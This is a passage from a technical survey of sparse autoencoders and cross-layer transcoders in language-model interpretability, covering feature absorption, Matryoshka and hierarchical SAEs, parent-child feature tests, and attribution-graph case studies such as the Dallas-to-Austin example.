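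The proof works for any narrow concept that always occurs with a broad one, as owl does with bird. Suppose the model's vector contains a direction b at every bird word and also a direction o if the bird is an owl, where b and o are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector is then b + o at "owl" and b at "robin".

The SAE has one feature for birds and one for owls. Let δ be the share of the bird direction that the owl feature takes over. The bird feature has direction b, with strength 1 on other birds and 1 − δ on owls. The owl feature has direction o + δb and strength 1 on owls. The reconstruction at "owl" is

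(1 − δ)b + (o + δb) = b + o,

which is perfect whatever the value of δ. The penalty is not the same, however. If owls make up 1% of tokens and other birds 4%, the average total strength is 0.01 × (2 − δ) + 0.04.

| Share absorbed (δ) | Bird feature's strength on owls | Owl feature's direction | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | o | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | o + 0.5b | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0 | o + b | 0.050 |

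Training therefore favours complete absorption, in which the bird feature is inactive on every owl. In the proof, the owl feature's direction can grow longer, but many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1. The owl feature then needs a strength of √2, and the average at full absorption is 0.054. Absorption still lowers the average, but by less. It also helps in a TopK SAE, because using one feature for an owl instead of two frees a place for another feature.

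In this example, the model marks every owl as a bird, but someone who looked only at the bird feature would wrongly conclude that it does not.

A strong penalty can remove the narrow concepts instead. *HiPACE* (2026) compares two ways to encode a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear. A compact code has one feature for fruit and loses what distinguishes the members, while a distributed code keeps the differences. The compact code becomes cheaper when

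λ > α² k / (k − 1),

where k is the number of members present at once and α is the size of what distinguishes each one. We can reproduce this threshold by charging λ for every active feature. The compact code then costs λ for its one feature and kα² in reconstruction error, while the distributed code costs kλ. With two members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With only one member it is infinite, so the compact code never wins for a word like "owl", which names a single kind of bird. *HiPACE* also uses the word "absorption", but for a broad feature replacing narrow ones, the reverse of what happens to the owls.

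### Gaps in trained dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. Every instance of "short" starts with S, just as every owl is a bird, although "starts with S" is not a category in the "is-a" sense.

In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only slightly similar to the S direction that a linear probe had found (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's). But the "short" feature was about five times as strong as the main S feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name the right first letter, but removing all of it except its component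 along the S direction had no significant effect. The model therefore represented and used the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the SAE's main S feature was inactive on that word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active features, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same pattern. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the broad feature does not activate at all and a single other feature activates in its place. The test also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to the position where the model answers.

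Simulations by Chanin and colleagues show that absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature still weakened, from a strength of 1.00 when the broad concept appeared alone to 0.67 when both concepts were present. So a gap in a broad feature does not prove that one concept implies the other. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could still use absorption to discover hierarchies, because it leaves a recognisable mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder, but they warn that such a mismatch may have other causes.

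### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first m features to reconstruct the vector alone, for several values of m. The main part of the loss is

Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²,

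where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m features only. For Gemma 2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the bird feature but not the owl feature. At "owl", the vector is b + o. The smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the bird feature is active, because it misses only o, and 2 if the bird feature is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss at every owl and removes at most λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is above 1. This protection works only if a dictionary boundary separates the two features. If "bird" and "owl" are both in the smallest dictionary, the new loss doesn't prevent one from absorbing the other.

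The table compares Matryoshka SAEs with standard ones on Gemma 2 2B. Both kinds had an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained (%) | 72 | 70 |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, though training took about 50% longer. A smaller experiment involved features closer to real categories. In a model trained on simple stories, a 300-feature SAE had a feature for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature had absorbed that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a separate Lily feature, but its female-names feature was still active on "Lily".

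However, the order from broad to narrow comes partly from the loss. The first features have to reconstruct as much of the input as possible without the later ones, which favours features that help with many tokens, but such features need not be hypernyms of anything. The researchers also choose the number of levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method does not guarantee the same useful features in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

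### Parents and children by design

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, put the hierarchy into the SAE itself. They start from Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a further step. Each broad feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 narrow features, which runs only when the broad feature is active and uses one narrow feature at a time. The reconstruction is

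ĥ = Σ_j [z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(D_j h)],

where the sum covers the active broad features. The first term is the broad feature's strength times its direction. In the second, D_j maps the model's vector into a space of only four or eight dimensions, SAE_j picks the narrow feature there, and U_j maps the result back.

This design reconstructed vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B better than a standard SAE did, and it absorbed fewer first letters. It also produced fewer duplicate features for different languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features at the last token of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 features, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE. English and German versions shared 3.3, compared with 2.5.

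In this design, a narrow feature can be active only when its parent is, so their occurring together is not evidence about the language model. The evidence has to come from what the features mean, and the published examples mix several relations. A feature for airports has a narrower one for US airports, which fits a category hierarchy, but it also has one for the token "airport". A feature for marriage has one for divorce, which is not a kind of marriage, and a feature for the San Francisco Bay Area has one for Stanford, which is a place within it. The looser description "topic and subtopic" would fit these examples better than "is-a".

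### Matching pursuit

A third remedy changes how the encoder chooses features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds the feature that best matches the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. For the word "owl", it might first pick a "bird" feature and then an "owl" feature. Because each search starts from the remainder, successive features tend to be nearly perpendicular. The theory of category vectors predicts the same relationship between a parent's vector and the difference between that vector and its child's.

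*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of its SAE on synthetic data from a known tree, in which features on the same level could also resemble each other. The new SAE recovered the structure faithfully, while a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct the data.

The advantage did not carry over to a language model. When Cao and colleagues trained the different kinds of SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but had noticeably more splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE. The owl example suggests a reason. If the dictionary already contains a combined feature in the direction b + o, rescaled to length 1, its match with the vector at "owl" is √2, compared with 1 for the pure bird feature. The algorithm picks the combined feature first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. So choosing features one at a time does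 not prevent absorption once the dictionary contains such a feature.

### Finding real pairs

Most SAEs don't indicate which features are parents of others, so researchers usually infer this from when the features are active. If a "bird" feature is active nearly every time an "owl" feature is, they count "bird" as the parent. Cao and colleagues found that this test produces many false pairs. One feature was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but the test counted it as the parent of most of the features they could interpret. The test also counted a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" as the child of a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", because the time feature was faintly active on those words for no apparent reason.

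Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to find the child concept's direction in the model, then check that the directions of both the parent and child features contribute to it. The false pair failed because the time feature contributed little to the direction for political parties. Their own SAE assigns every feature a parent and reassigns unused features during training. More of its pairs met both conditions than pairs from other SAEs did, and its absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs. However, some of its pairs still failed the second condition, and more of its features were never active. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of SAEs together with the links between their features.

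The broadest comparison so far uses images instead of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on vectors from three image encoders. They built graphs linking broader (parent) features to narrower (child) ones, then measured several properties separately, including whether children were more specific than their parents and whether the two were active together.

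Even a standard TopK SAE did well on some of these measures. About a third of its features belonged to the graph, and children were usually more specific than their parents. But the graph was mostly limited to two levels, as it was for every other kind of SAE except a Matryoshka SAE that limits the number of active features at several nested levels. About a third of the features in that SAE's graph were on the third level of the graph or deeper, but those below the second level were hardly more specific than those above them.

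In the design by Muchane and colleagues, child features were almost never more specific than their parents, and many features had no clear interpretation. This is a reason not to treat a built-in tree as a discovered one, though the design may work better on text. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption in every approach that produced usable graphs. The parent stays active but tends to weaken as the child gets stronger, much like the partial absorption in the simulations by Chanin and colleagues. Matryoshka SAEs had less of the complete form of absorption but still had the soft form.

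Some of the groups made sense for reasons other than category membership. One bird feature covered several kinds of bird as well as angels, probably because of their wings. A feature for "pool" covered swimming pools and billiards tables, which have little in common except the word. The encoder had learned from images with captions, and it evidently grouped the two because their captions shared that word.

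### No single set of units

If SAEs found the model's basic concepts, a larger dictionary would contain the features of a smaller one plus some that the smaller one had missed. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). According to Bussmann and colleagues, when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's features were new. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. If a dictionary grew from 1,000 to 2,000 features, for example, about 670 would be new and about 1,330 would cover what the original 1,000 did.

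The extra features have two possible explanations. The model may have many narrow concepts that lie close together, which a small dictionary merges for lack of space. Or the narrow features may be combinations of simpler ones, which the sparsity penalty merges because they often occur together. Leask and colleagues provided evidence for the second explanation by training another SAE on the first SAE's feature directions. Chanin and colleagues describe an example from related work in which this method split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

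That decomposition is not a category tree, because "physicist" is a category that includes Einstein, while "starts with E" describes the spelling of his name. Both explanations may be right, each for different features. Either way, the number of levels between "owl" and "animal" in a dictionary depends on the dictionary's size and sparsity, so we cannot take it as the number of levels in the model.

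Another problem is that features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because an untrained transformer still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "owl", and a person or a language model will readily label it.

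Heap and colleagues' result means that a high interpretability score is weak evidence about what training has added, but it does not mean that features from trained models are meaningless. Muchane and colleagues cite the study as a reason to test absorption and duplication instead of relying on automated scores. Researchers could use the same baseline for hierarchies by applying a parent-child test to an untrained copy of the model and counting how many pairs appear by chance. Grandien and colleagues compared their graphs with randomly chosen features, but that does not show what an untrained network would produce.

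### The same feature in several layers

Researchers have to match features between layers to learn whether broad or narrow concepts come first, because a hierarchy within one dictionary doesn't show layer order. Daniel Balcells and colleagues did this for neighbouring layers in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024). Many features passed through unchanged, as expected in a residual stream. Others resembled logical combinations of earlier features. Some became more specialised in later layers, which is the opposite of a steady progression from narrow concepts to broad ones.

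Persistent features also cause a counting problem. If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that lasts for ten layers may appear as ten separate features. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, a cross-layer transcoder avoids this duplication. Instead of reconstructing a vector, it learns features that reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. A feature that becomes active in layer ℓ can contribute directly to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

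MLP output in layer ℓ′ ≈ Σ_{ℓ ≤ ℓ′} W(ℓ → ℓ′) z(ℓ).

Here z(ℓ) holds the strengths of the features that start in layer ℓ, and W(ℓ → ℓ′) converts them into their contribution to layer ℓ′. One feature that contributes to many layers can therefore replace a chain of ten copies, so the choice of tool again affects whether the same computation looks like ten steps or one.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder and added correction terms for its errors. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the next token. This produced an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their effects as links. They removed the weak links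 and grouped related features by hand.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The simplified graph contains these paths:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general ("say a capital").
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin".
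- "Texas" and "say a capital" also raise that score directly.
- "Dallas" features also activate "Austin" features directly, without going through "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its main steps in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

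This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The changes in the model's answers matter most, because the researchers' intervention automatically causes some of the changes in other features. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" means the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

This example was chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they can miss steps in which one feature affects another by changing where the model attends.

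The researchers made the broad nodes in these graphs, such as "Texas", by grouping features and labeling each group, so the broad concept comes partly from their grouping. One feature in the "Texas" group responds mainly to law and government in Texas. Features this narrow may be a product of the transcoder, since feature splitting affects transcoders as well as SAEs. The interventions show that the group works as a unit in this prompt, but they don't show that the model has a single representation of Texas.

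### Sequence or hierarchy

The Dallas graph is a sequence of steps with parallel routes, and the steps don't move to progressively broader concepts. The first goes from a city to the state that contains it, and the next goes from that state to another city. Neither is an "is-a" relation, since Dallas is not a kind of Texas. The link from "say a capital" to "say Austin" resembles one, because Austin is a capital, but it runs from the broad concept to the narrow one.

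The steps also don't divide neatly between layers. Features in the first layer sometimes affect much later features or even the output directly. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths, neither on a higher level than the other. One estimates the size of the answer, the other computes its last digit, and the results combine to give 95.

Across many prompts, the graphs usually begin with features for tokens, continue with more abstract features in the middle, and end with features that promote particular output tokens. The clearest evidence comes from translated text. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features each time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. More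 generally, translations of the same paragraph shared many more features in the middle layers than in the first and last ones.

These middle features are abstract in that they don't depend on the language, but that doesn't place them higher in a category tree. A feature for "large" in any language is no more general in meaning than the word "large". The first part of the path does combine some parts into wholes. For example, the pieces of the French word "contraire" ("opposite") together activate a feature for opposites in many languages.

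In the closest example to a category hierarchy, features for various kinds of harmful content feed into a more general feature for harmful requests, as "owl" and "robin" might feed into "bird". However, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the general feature to fine-tuning, which joined concepts the model had learned in pretraining. The example therefore shows that a model can build a broad concept from narrower ones, but not that next-token prediction on ordinary text was enough to build this one.
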